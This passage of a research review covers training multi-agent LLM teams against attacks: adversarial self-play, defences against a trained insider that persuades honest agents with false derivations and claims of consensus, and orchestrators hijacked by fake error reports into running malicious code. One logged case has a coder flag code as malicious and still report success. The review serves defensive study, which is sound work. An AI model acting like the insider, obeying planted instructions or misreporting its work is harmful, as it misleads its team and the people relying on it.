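But training doesn't let an agent see more of the exchange. In a chain, the sender still reads only what the coder wrote, and if that looks harmless, even a well-trained sender may have no reason to object. The weakness of self-checks is therefore at least as good an argument for a monitor that sees the whole exchange as for training the whole team. The single point of failure can also return when all the agents run on one backbone model, because text that fools one of them will probably fool the others.

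*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made the point about overfitting before AdvEvo-MARL. It describes ordinary safety training as a loop in which attackers study a finished model and developers then fix the weaknesses the attackers found. The attackers overfit to a model that is about to change, and the developers always lag behind the attacks. The paper's method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model as both attacker and defender at the same time.

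SecAlign's fixed training data led to an unwanted behavior in the model, but Meta-SecAlign corrected it by varying the data, without using a learning attacker. Experiments are needed to determine whether the attacker has to learn.

### Evo-MARL's evolving prompts

An earlier method, *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025), used part of this approach. It trained a chain of three agents that analyse a problem, solve it and verify the answer. In each run, the training program picks one agent at random and inserts attack prompts into its reply and the reply of every later agent, to simulate an attack that is already spreading.

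The team earns 1 point if its final response is safe and another 0.5 if the answer is correct, and it loses points for unsafe or incorrect responses. The score for correctness discourages the team from refusing everything. All the agents share one set of weights, so training takes fewer resources.

The attacker in Evo-MARL is a pool of prompts. A program makes random changes to the prompts, recombines them, tests the results on the team, and builds the next generation from the most successful ones. Pan and colleagues did not train the attacker with reinforcement learning because they expected the attack and defense objectives to conflict.

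In tests of the method on small Qwen2.5 models, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, fell from 69% to 48% with 1.5 billion parameters and from 76% to 68% with 3 billion. Out of 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark, the team of smaller models solved five more than before and the team of larger models solved three more.

The trained 1.5B team was safer than an untrained 7B team on two of the three attack collections, but it had already been safer on both before training. The comparison therefore doesn't support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that training can do as much for safety as a larger model. On MultiJail, for instance, attacks succeeded in 17% of cases against the untrained 1.5B team and 44% against the 7B team. On HarmBench, the third collection, attacks succeeded more often against the trained 1.5B team (48%) than against the untrained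 7B team (36%).

### Training both sides in AdvEvo-MARL

AdvEvo-MARL replaces the pool of evolving prompts with attackers that are themselves LLMs in training. The attackers first learn to write attacks in a warm-up on about 4,000 examples, before they train against the defenders. If their first attacks were weak, the defenders would learn little from them.

After the warm-up, both sides train together. An attacker rewrites a known jailbreak prompt. The defenders, which are the working agents, have to cope with the attack while doing an ordinary task, here one of 4,000 mathematics problems. They exchange messages and produce a final response. The training program then scores both sides and adjusts their weights, so the attacker and the defenders are both slightly better by the next attack.

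In simplified form, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}(\theta,\phi)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the defenders' weights, $\phi$ for the attackers' weights, and $R_{\text{def}}$ for the defenders' score. The attackers look for the prompts that push this score as low as possible, and the defenders look for the behaviour that keeps it high even then. Mathematicians call this a minimax problem.

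If training solved the problem exactly, the defenders would be as safe as possible against the worst attack that any attacker of this kind could write. In practice, training changes both sides in small steps from their current behavior, and the defenders train only against the attacks that these particular attackers discover. A low attack success rate at the end of training may therefore mean either that the defenders are strong or that the attackers have stopped finding new attacks.

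The defenders' score combines safety, success at the task and correct format, which is needed so that a program can find the answer in the agent's output. The relative weights of these terms affect how readily the team refuses, and AdvEvo-MARL changes them halfway through training.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) uses a similar contest to train a single tool-using agent. The attacker writes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool outputs, and its reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. The defender's reward covers usefulness as well as safety, so the attacker can also get a higher reward when the defender fails a task without doing anything unsafe.

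### The shared group baseline

In reinforcement learning, the total score from a run, called the return, is hard to interpret on its own. A return of 2 is excellent if other runs get 0 but unremarkable if they also get 2. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the return. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the agent did.

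AdvEvo-MARL uses the average return of the agent's group as the baseline. Defenders share one baseline and attackers share another. For a group of $N$ agents with returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the advantage of agent $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

Suppose two defenders ignore a planted instruction and each get a reward of 2, while the third obeys it and gets −1. The baseline is (2 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 1, so the advantages are 1, 1 and −2. Training makes the first two agents' replies somewhat more likely and the third agent's reply much less likely. Without a baseline, each good reply would get a stronger push than the bad one, even though the bad one most needs to change.

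The comparison is fairest when the agents face similar difficulties. An agent that is usually the first to receive an attack may get lower rewards than the other agents even if it does its job just as well, and the shared baseline doesn't correct for this.

Pan and colleagues also trained a version without the shared baseline. Training was less stable, and performance declined in the later stages. Over the last 50 training steps, the defenders' replies became about 13.3% shorter and contained less information. Pan and colleagues interpret this as overcaution, since an agent that writes less has fewer chances to write something harmful. With the baseline, the defenders received higher rewards throughout training, and the attackers' rewards fell over time.

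### Three topologies and three kinds of attack

The main tests used teams of three agents running on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The agents formed a chain, a tree or a complete graph. Pan and colleagues attacked them in three ways:

- NetSafe is an existing test of how unsafe content spreads between agents, with its own data set.
- AutoInject inserts malicious text into the agents' messages.
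- UserHijack puts the attack into the user's instructions.

For AutoInject and UserHijack, the legitimate tasks were competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The attack prompts came from a pool of 300 sampled from three public collections. Although the teams trained against a learning attacker, they were tested on fixed prompts, so the results don't measure how they would do against a new attacker trained to defeat them.

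The comparison systems were an untrained team, a team whose agents all checked their own input, and a team with one guard agent that read every message. These are the results for the 7B models when the attack came through the user's instructions on AIME, with the attack success rate first and the contagion rate second:

| System | Chain | Tree | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.58% / 25.58% | 35% / 33.33% | 28.33% / 48.75% |
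| Self-checking | 16.67% / 17.69% | 30% / 34.58% | 38.33% / 53.33% |
| With a guard agent | 13.33% / 10.66% | 5% / 21.25% | 8.33% / 41.25% |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 1.67% / 0.56% | 0% / 4.44% | 6.67% / 36.11% |

AdvEvo-MARL had its best result with the tree. The untrained team gave a harmful final response in 21 of 60 cases, the guarded team in three and the trained team in none. Few of the trained agents misbehaved before the final response, so the result didn't depend on a last agent correcting the others.

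On the complete graph, the trained team did better than the guard by only one problem (four harmful responses against five), and more than a third of its agents behaved unsafely at some point. In this topology, one agent that falls for the attack exposes all the others. The team often recovered before the final response, but in a system with tools this might be too late, because a coder that has already sent out customer records can't undo that.

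### Where the guard wins

Across all the tests and both model sizes, the trained team had a lower attack success rate than the guarded team of the same size in 37 of 42 comparisons. The guarded team had the lower rate in four, and the two tied in one. This is a strong result for a method that adds no extra agent, although many of the differences amount to a few cases.

Three of the four results in which the guard did better than training came from the 3B team. When hijacked instructions accompanied science questions in the complete graph, attacks succeeded in 10.61% of cases with a guard and 17.68% after training. On NetSafe in a chain, the rates were 1.98% and 6.93%, and the gap in contagion rates was much wider, at 2.23% with the guard and 35.64% after training. The larger trained team had a slightly lower attack success rate than its guarded counterpart in the NetSafe chain, but a much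 higher contagion rate, 19.14% against 2.72%.

It seems that the trained agents often let unsafe content through for a while before correcting it, whereas the guard stopped it in transit. The two defences could work together, but the main results don't include a trained team with a guard.

Pan and colleagues also ran the tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model OpenAI released in 2024, without training it further. It matched or beat the trained teams in many of the tests. In the three tests that used the complete graph and hijacked instructions, its attack success rate was at most 1.14% and its contagion rate was at most 2.43%. In the same tests, the trained 7B team's attack success rate ranged from 6.67% to 14.86% and its contagion rate from 28.48% to 40.48%.

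AdvEvo-MARL thus made easily fooled open models fairly robust, but in the hardest topology they were still less robust than an inexpensive commercial model. The method's benefit for a model that starts out strong is unknown.

### Errors in the reported figures

Some of Pan and colleagues' claims about these results don't match their data. They write that the trained teams strive to keep the contagion rate below 35% in every setting. On AIME, in the complete graph with malicious text inserted into messages, the rate reached 50.42% for the 3B team and 45.22% for the 7B team, and it exceeded 35% in several other cases.

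The AdvEvo-MARL paper also says that the attack success rate of the other systems rose as high as 65.53% in the complete graph, but that figure is the contagion rate for the self-checking 3B team on science questions. The attack success rate in the same test was 34.85%. The abstract gives 38.33% as the highest attack success rate among the other systems, yet the untrained 3B team reached 42.57% on NetSafe. This last error slightly understates AdvEvo-MARL's advantage, so the mistakes don't all favor it.

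The AIME set has 60 questions, so a single question moves a rate by 1.67 percentage points. Two of the trained 3B team's attack success rates in the complete graph, 6.73% and 4%, don't correspond to a whole number of questions and may be averages over several runs or misprints. These issues don't overturn the large differences from the untrained teams, but a gap of two or three points between AdvEvo-MARL and a guard is weak evidence.

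The tests also cover a narrower range of threats than the word "attack" suggests. The October 2025 abstract listed prompt injection among the threats to multi-agent systems, but the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML mentions only jailbreaks and adversarial collaboration, which fits the experiments better. Most of the attacks were meant to make the team produce harmful text, and none tested whether a team would email customer records to a stranger.

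### Does the attacker have to learn?

For comparison, Pan and colleagues trained another team against prompts from a fixed pool. On NetSafe, the attack success rate was about 12 percentage points lower for the team that had trained against learning attackers. With AutoInject and UserHijack, that team's advantage was marginal.

So the benefit of a learning attacker is clear in only one of the three kinds of attack. The comparison also doesn't show how well a better fixed pool would work. A developer with a large and varied collection of attacks might get most of the benefit without training a second set of models.

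Pan and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from the variety of the attacks. They measured variety by how much the attackers' prompts differed in meaning from the prompts the attackers started with. It went up and down early in training and then rose steadily, while the defenders became more robust. The explanation is plausible, but almost anything that improves during training will rise along with the defenders' robustness. A better test would limit the attackers' variety in one training run and compare the resulting defenders with those from a normal run.

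The team trained against learning attackers also did better on ordinary tasks, by up to 4 points on LiveCodeBench. It isn't obvious why training against more inventive jailbreaks would make agents better programmers. The reported rates imply about 175 programming problems, so 4 points would be about seven problems, and chance could explain much of that gain.

### Joint against individual training

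The evidence for training a whole team together comes from another comparison, in which Pan and colleagues trained the defenders one at a time. Compared with this, joint training again lowered the attack success rate on NetSafe by about 12 points and improved task performance by up to 4 points. The differences in the other attack tests were smaller. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to collaborative defence, in which agents learn to make up for one another's failures. Agents can't practise this when trained alone.

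Another group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), has since tested the same idea in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, using teams of four agents built on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. One team was a chain, and the other was a hierarchy in which three agents analysed the request and a fourth combined their work. The first agent in the chain and the final agent in the hierarchy ran on a version of the model whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed.

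There was no learning attacker. For each of 380 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, the team produced eight runs. A run counted as good for a given agent if the team's final response was safe (or correct, for a harmless prompt) and the agent's own message was acceptable too. DPO then made each agent's messages from good runs more likely relative to its messages from bad runs. The attack success rates on HarmBench were:

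| Training | Chain | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.77% | 52.83% |
| Each agent separately | 41.51% | 34.59% |
| All agents jointly | 25.79% | 25.16% |

In the chain, separate training barely reduced successful attacks, while joint training cut them by about two fifths. Separate training helped much more in the hierarchy, perhaps because the unsafe agent there wrote the final response, so correcting that agent alone prevented many failures.

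These results support joint training more strongly than the comparison in AdvEvo-MARL does, but they don't isolate the effect of collaboration. Joint training used the messages of all four agents to train a single set of added weights, while separate training gave each agent its own set, trained only on that agent's messages. Some of the gain may therefore come from the shared weights having more examples to learn from.

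The unsafe agent also took part in the training. This is realistic for a company that has unknowingly installed a badly behaved model and can retrain it. But an attacker who controls an agent on the team would not submit it for safety training, so the results don't show how well the other three agents would resist an agent like that.

Joint training helped less when all four agents started with their normal safety training. In the hierarchy, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell only from 19.50% to 18.24%. On StrongReject, another collection of harmful requests, it fell from 86.58% to 80.51%, so the team still complied with most of them.

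Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents on different machines, perhaps with different owners, could train jointly without handing their data to a central trainer. In their method, each agent trains its own copy of the added weights, and the agents then average their copies. Each agent also keeps a running record of how far its copy has differed from the average and uses it to correct its next round of training. This brought the attack success rates to 25.16% in the chain and 26.42% in the hierarchy, about the same as central training. With averaging alone, the rates were 42.14% and 37.11%. Joint training therefore seems to need more coordination between the learners than occasional averaging provides.

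### Effects on the team's ordinary work

AdvEvo-MARL had little effect on accuracy when no attack was present. The 7B team did better than an untrained 7B team on all three kinds of task, although it had trained only on mathematics problems. The largest gain Pan and colleagues report is 3.67 points, which would be about two questions on AIME. The 3B team lost up to 3 points. These changes are too small to show that safety training makes agents more capable, but they suggest that it didn't ruin these agents the way SecAlign ruined its agent.

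Chen and colleagues tested whether jointly trained teams refuse more harmless requests, using XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. After training, the chain with the unsafe agent refused 11.2% of the prompts, up from 6.4%, and the hierarchy refused 15.2%, up from 8.4%. The two teams' accuracy on mathematics problems changed by less than 2 percentage points. Accuracy on mathematics, science and programming doesn't reveal this kind of refusal because few examination questions sound dangerous.

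## Training agents to hold a correct answer against a dishonest colleague

Suppose four agents are discussing what Python returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Three of them answer 10. The fourth, an insider, writes out the addition, gets 12 and declares the matter settled. Training an agent to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions doesn't help here, because the discussion contains neither.

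*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records an exchange in which one of the honest agents, which had answered 10 in the first round, wrote that it agreed with the insider's calculation and changed its answer to 12.

### An insider that learns to persuade

Each debate in Ju and colleagues' study has three honest agents, which run on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and one insider. Each agent first answers a multiple-choice question alone. The agents then read one another's arguments for two more rounds before the honest ones submit their final answers. The group's answer is the majority answer among the honest agents, so the insider can change it only by persuading them.

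The insider runs on a smaller model with four billion parameters. Ju and colleagues trained it against a simulation of the honest agents. During a debate, it uses the same simulation to choose the most promising of eight possible messages. It learned to write derivations that seem to lead to the wrong option and to claim that the group had already agreed on that option.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, 68.9% of the honest agents' final answers were correct without an attack. The insider lowered this to 61.0% before any training and to 25.4% once fully trained. One of the three honest agents was told to be extremely suggestible, which made the team easier to fool. But if only that agent had adopted wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen no lower than about 46%, so the two neutral agents must often have adopted them too.

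Having an LLM read the finished transcripts didn't help much. It identified the insider in 13.0% of attacked debates and accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider.

### Learning from the answers given without an insider

The defence fine-tunes the honest agents' model with DPO. Ju and colleagues take each honest agent's turn in an attacked debate, along with everything the agent had read by then. They look up the same agent's answer from the same round when the team discussed that question without an insider. The model then writes four new replies to the attacked debate. They label a reply "consistent" if it gives the attack-free answer and "swayed" otherwise. If none of the four is consistent, the model writes eight more.

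The debate about the Python sum came from the test questions, so it was not used in training, but it shows what a preference pair looks like. The preferred reply here is made up, and the example assumes that the agent also answered 10 in the second round of the attack-free debate:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What the agent has read | The question, its own earlier answer (10), two colleagues who also chose 10, and the insider's argument for 12 |
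| Attack-free answer in the same round | 10 |
| Preferred reply (consistent) | "1 + 2 + 3 + 4 is 10, so the calculation that gives 12 contains an error." Answer: 10 |
| Rejected reply (swayed) | The agent accepts the insider's calculation. Answer: 12 |

The model in training generates both replies, as in Meta-SecAlign. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, so a developer can use questions without an answer key.

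The eight extra attempts matter because the method needs at least one consistent reply to form a training pair. If the agent would keep its answer only one time in ten, four attempts would produce a consistent reply in 34% of cases, and twelve would do so in 72%. When all twelve replies are swayed, there is no pair to train on, so the training strengthens resistance the model already shows some of the time, and the model learns nothing directly from arguments that sway it every time.

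Ju and colleagues set aside 644 of the 6,296 pairs in the full set for checking. They trained only a small set of added weights, in two passes over the data. Unlike the attackers in AdvEvo-MARL, the insider did not keep learning while the agents trained against it.

### Accuracy with and without the defence

The test used 400 new MMLU-Pro questions, each debated three times. Ju and colleagues compared the trained agents with three filters that hide some messages from an agent before it replies. One filter (W-MSR) removes the disagreeing reply with the least support. Another (SAC) uses an LLM to score the replies and removes one that scores below the agent's own, if any. The last (CP-WBFT) hides replies from every colleague whose measured confidence is lower than the agent's.

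They also tested the trained agents against P-RL, a persuader that another research group had built on a different model and trained on questions about common misconceptions. The honest agents' accuracy was:

| Defence | No attack | Ju and colleagues' insider | P-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| Filter by support | 68.4% | 46.1% | not tested |
| Filter by LLM score | 68.3% | 36.8% | not tested |
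| Filter by confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% | not tested |
| Defence training | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

The insider lowered the undefended team's score by 43.5 percentage points and the trained team's by 2.5. The best filter recovered a little under half of the undefended team's loss. It removes only one reply, so the insider's false answer still gets through once an honest agent has accepted it and repeats it.

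The result for P-RL is encouraging because the agents never trained against it, so they can't simply have memorised their own insider's phrasing. But P-RL also argues for an assigned wrong option in the same kind of debate, so it is fairly similar to the training attacks. Ju and colleagues rebuilt or borrowed four other persuaders for their experiments but did not test the trained agents against any of them.

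They also acknowledge that they did not retrain the insider against the defence. This is a serious gap, because training made the insider dangerous. That training needed records of about 3,000 past debates and roughly another 3,000 live ones, which a long-standing member of a busy system could collect. An insider that practised on the hardened agents might find arguments that still work on them, so the 68.8% applies only to attackers that haven't done so.

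### When the agent was wrong to begin with

The labelling rule does not take into account whether the attack-free answer is correct. Suppose the agent would have answered 6 without the insider. In the attacked debate, the insider argues for 12 and an honest colleague argues for 10, the correct answer. If the agent now answers 10, the rule labels the reply as swayed because it differs from 6. Training then makes the correct reply less likely relative to one that stays at 6.

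About 31% of final answers in the attack-free test debates were wrong, so the training data probably contains many pairs that reward a wrong answer. Many of these pairs do little harm because the insider argues only for wrong options, so the rejected reply is wrong too. A pair does harm when the agent would have moved to the right answer.

Because the rule compares answers from the same round, it leaves the agent some room to change its mind. If honest colleagues persuade the agent to switch from 6 to 10 by the second round of the attack-free debate, its consistent answer for that round is 10, and training rewards the change. The agent learns to answer as it would without the insider, rather than to stick to its first answer.

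However, the insider in the training data always tries to mislead. A member who argues alone and forcefully for the right answer looks much like the insider, so an agent could learn to dismiss both.

### What happens when models learn only to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained some models only on examples of resisting a wrong argument, others only on examples of accepting a right one, and a third group on an equal mix. They called the mix Persuasion-Balanced Training.

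In half of their test dialogues, the model had given a correct answer and its partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model was wrong and its partner was right. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were:

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a good correction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.52% | 61.50% | 58.01% |
| Resisting only | 50.72% | 13.67% | 32.19% |
| Accepting only | 41.69% | 66.21% | 53.95% |
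| Balanced | 80.41% | 68.72% | 74.56% |

When trained only to resist, the model accepted fewer than one in seven good corrections. It also didn't keep correct answers more often, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The trade-off was clearer in smaller models. After such training, Mistral-7B kept 64.69% of its correct answers, up from 25.28%, but its acceptance of good corrections fell from 65.60% to 22.40%.

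To create the balanced data, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the program generated several replies, for example one that gave way and one that held firm, and let the conversation continue from each. Every reply $y$ then received the score

$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

where $\mathrm{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that directly follow it. Suppose an agent holds on to a right answer and its partner then gives the right answer in both possible continuations. The agent's reply scores 3. If it gives way instead and both continuations are wrong, it scores 0, so training prefers the reply that held firm. When the agent starts out wrong, the same formula favours the reply that accepts the correction.

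Examples of resistance were more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to make the two kinds equal in number. They then used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, followed by DPO. Labelling replies as preferred depends on knowing the right answers, a requirement that Ju and colleagues' method avoids.

Balanced training also made the large model work better with an untrained model with 8 billion parameters. When both models were untrained, the team's accuracy on trivia questions could drop by 8.7 percentage points depending on which model answered first, because the weaker model often persuaded the stronger one to abandon a correct answer. Balanced training removed most of this drop and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. A large model trained only to resist made its weaker partner perform consistently worse.

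Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied when a smaller model with balanced training changes its answer. It switched when it gave the new answer a high probability and its current answer a low one, and these two probabilities alone predicted about 96% of its decisions. How confident the two sides sounded made no significant difference. This should help against an insider that relies on sounding confident, but it offers less protection against one that picks a wrong answer the model already rates as plausible. A model that gives its own wrong answer a high probability will also still reject the correction.

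### Resistance depends on the training recipe

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with three rounds of pressure on single models. They called the two possible failures gullibility and stubbornness. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with almost anything. It accepted 98.74% of good corrections on MMLU-Pro questions, but it also abandoned 96.65% of its correct answers when its partner argued against them. An undefended model's high acceptance rate is therefore a poor standard for a trained model, which should accept fewer arguments overall and choose better among them.

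Tan and colleagues used DPO to train a model on a mix of examples that reward resisting false claims and accepting true ones. The model's accuracy on safety questions under misleading pressure rose from 4.21% to 76.54%.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) fine-tuned single models on conversations in which persuasion had worked. GPT-4o-mini then resisted in 98.6% of cases, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%, even after training on their own failures. Other Llama models improved a great deal in the two earlier studies, so the cause is more likely to be how Huang and colleagues trained the models than something about Llama itself. Ju and colleagues report their defence for only one model, so other models may not gain as much.

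### Did the hardened agents become stubborn?

Ju and colleagues' results only partly resolve this. The trained agents' accuracy without an attack rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, so they clearly didn't stop answering questions the way some of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' models did. The rise also makes it unlikely that they lost much accuracy by rejecting good corrections.

But an agent that ignored its colleagues completely would score the same as it does alone, and the published figures don't rule out that this score is close to 71%. Such an agent would miss some corrections from honest colleagues but also avoid some of their mistakes, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

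So far, there is good evidence that the defence helps agents resist a dishonest colleague, but only indirect evidence that they can still learn from one another. A direct test of that would start an agent on a wrong answer, have one colleague argue for the right one, and compare how often the agent accepts the correction before and after training. Ju and colleagues don't report such a test.

The obvious remedy is to combine the two methods. A developer could keep Ju and colleagues' pairs for questions with no known answer, then add pairs in which a lone colleague is right and the preferred reply accepts that colleague's answer. The added pairs would need an answer key, but it need not be expensive, since Stengel-Eskin and colleagues got their improvement from ordinary trivia questions.

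### Rewarding stable answers and agreement

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, take a different approach, called uncertainty-driven policy optimisation (UDPO). They noticed that teams tend to reach wrong answers after debates in which agents keep changing their minds or can't agree. UDPO uses reinforcement learning to reward the opposite behaviour. In simplified notation, an agent's reward is

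$$R = w_1 r_{\text{stable}} + w_2 r_{\text{agree}} + w_3 r_{\text{group}} + w_4 r_{\text{correct}}$$

The term $r_{\text{stable}}$ falls whenever an agent changes its answer, and $r_{\text{agree}}$ falls when pairs of agents disagree. The term $r_{\text{group}}$ is high if the final vote is clear and removing any one agent would not change it. The last term, $r_{\text{correct}}$, is 1 if the group's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ differ between agents. Agents that wavered most before training get more reward for stability and less for a correct result.

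Only the last term depends on whether the answer is right, so agents can gain little by resisting an insider. Suppose that all the weights are 1 and that five agents agree on the same wrong answer from the start. Their reward is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. If four agents instead hold the right answer throughout, against one insider that never changes its wrong answer, four of the ten pairs disagree, so $r_{\text{agree}}$ is 0.6. With five possible answers, $r_{\text{group}}$ is about 0.56. The total is then 1 + 0.6 + 0.56 + 1 = 3.16, so the honest agents earn only 0.16 more than they would for being unanimously wrong.

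Even so, the reported results are strong. Tang and colleagues tested teams of five different open models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). They compromised up to three agents by adding subtle errors to their reasoning. The teams' accuracy was:

| Task | Training | No attack | One compromised | Two compromised | Three compromised |
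|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 68.4% | 54.9% | 41.8% | 9.4% |
| GSM8K | UDPO | 92.3% | 79.6% | 68.9% | 56.2% |
| TruthfulQA | None | 71.8% | 58.7% | 45.9% | 23.8% |
| TruthfulQA | UDPO | 88.7% | 82.4% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | None | 75.4% | 63.2% | 51.6% | 29.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | UDPO | 91.5% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 73.9% |

Much of the trained teams' lead existed before any attack. On GSM8K with one compromised agent, the untrained team lost 13.5 percentage points and the trained team lost 12.7, so training made the team better at mathematics but hardly reduced the damage from the attack. On the other two tasks, training roughly halved the damage. Training did reduce the damage on GSM8K when three agents were compromised, with the untrained team losing 59 points and the trained team losing 36.

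The results with three compromised agents also suggest that the attackers were fairly weak. Two honest agents can't outvote three that insist on the same wrong answer, yet the trained team was right 70.7% of the time on TruthfulQA. The compromised agents must often have made different mistakes or let the others correct them. Ju and colleagues' insider never changes its answer, and nobody has tested a UDPO-trained team against it.

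Some of Tang and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate test with Qwen-3, they report that one malicious agent lowered the trained team's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.2 points, to 77.2%. That implies 82.4% without an attack, but elsewhere they report 90.2% for a trained team of five Qwen-3 agents. If both results describe the same kind of team, the loss was 13 points on GSM8K, and 21.8 points on TruthfulQA instead of the reported 14.8.

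Tang and colleagues also trained versions with one of the rewards removed. Without an attack, removing the stability reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 92.3% to 86.5%, so discouraging changes of mind seems to have helped these teams reason, at least when combined with the reward for correct answers. But they didn't distinguish between changes from wrong to right and changes from right to wrong. The trained agents changed their answers far less often, and some of the changes they stopped making may have been corrections.

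## The case for securing the system instead of the agents

The methods described so far make individual agents harder to fool. The opposing view is that an attacker can compromise a system even when every agent in it acts reasonably from its own perspective. For example, a reading agent reports what a document contained, an orchestrator (the agent that assigns the work) picks a sensible next step, and a coding agent does what a trusted agent asked, but the combination causes harm. On this view, the developer should assume that some agent will eventually be fooled, and should control which text can become an instruction and what each agent can do.

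### Hijacked by an error report

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested the open-source multi-agent frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent, making five set-ups in total. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, except in CrewAI, which worked only with the two OpenAI models.

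In each test, the user asked the system to open a file or web page that the attacker controlled. The content looked like an error report about the task. Orchestrators use such reports to decide what to do next, so the fake one led them to pass the attacker's program to an agent that could run code. Security researchers call a component fooled in this way a "confused deputy", because it uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

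When the attack came from a web page, the malicious program ran in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the set-up, and in 100% for one combination of model and set-up. Three older injection texts had success rates of only 0% or 1%. The reported averages are hard to reproduce, since the simple means of the rates for each model run from 48.5% to 76.5%, but the systems were highly vulnerable by either measure.

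Triedman and colleagues also asked the systems directly to run a program of this kind. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. GPT-4o-mini refused 86% of the time and ran it in 6% of trials. The Gemini models never refused, and they ran it in about 40% of trials. So only the OpenAI results support the claim that the attack works on agents that refuse harmful actions. With GPT-4o, the web page attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, compared with none for the direct request.

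The logs help explain this. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code. Another agent then wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. Developers design orchestrators to work around failed steps, and an orchestrator can treat a refusal as one of them.

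These results are limited evidence about defence training. The agents resisted the three older texts, but that doesn't show that they resisted injection in general. The false error report is an instruction in a tool result, the kind that methods like SecAlign train a model to ignore. Triedman and colleagues did not test any such method, and all four models date from 2024.

Still, training is difficult here because agents are supposed to report errors. A well-trained agent that reads a false error report might decline to act on it but still describe it to the orchestrator, which trusts that agent's messages.

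### Secure agents, insecure team

Peters-Gill and colleagues started from agents with much firmer protection. Each used CaMeL, which splits an agent into two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. An instruction planted in that text can distort a summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on how well the models are trained.

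Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the guarantee does not extend to a team. Suppose an agent reads untrusted data through a tool and can then send a request to a second agent. For some user tasks, the request will include that data. The second agent bases its plan on the request, so the attacker's text can change the plan. The same thing happens when an agent reports to its superior and receives a new request based on the report. The proof covers any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, if the agents are flexible enough to handle such tasks.

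In practice the gap was small. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, protecting each agent separately cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering, as in the theft of the job applicants' data. Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave the agents a separate channel for data and had the software block any instruction that contained data from a tool, after which no attack succeeded.

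On AssetOpsBench, a test in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialists, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the separate channel lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with the separate channel. If that trend continues, these losses will matter less as models improve.

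### Harmful text and unauthorised actions

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal training addresses the wrong kind of harm. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold them. But whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised, so emailing a file of customer records may be a routine task or a theft.

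They propose judging an action $a$ by three conditions:

$$S^*(a) = C(a) \land R(a) \land B(a)$$

$C(a)$ holds if the action accomplishes what the user wanted. $R(a)$ holds if the action uses only authority within the set $A$ that the user granted, written $\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A$. $B(a)$ holds if no attacker is directing the action. The symbol $\land$ means "and", so a safe action must meet all three conditions.

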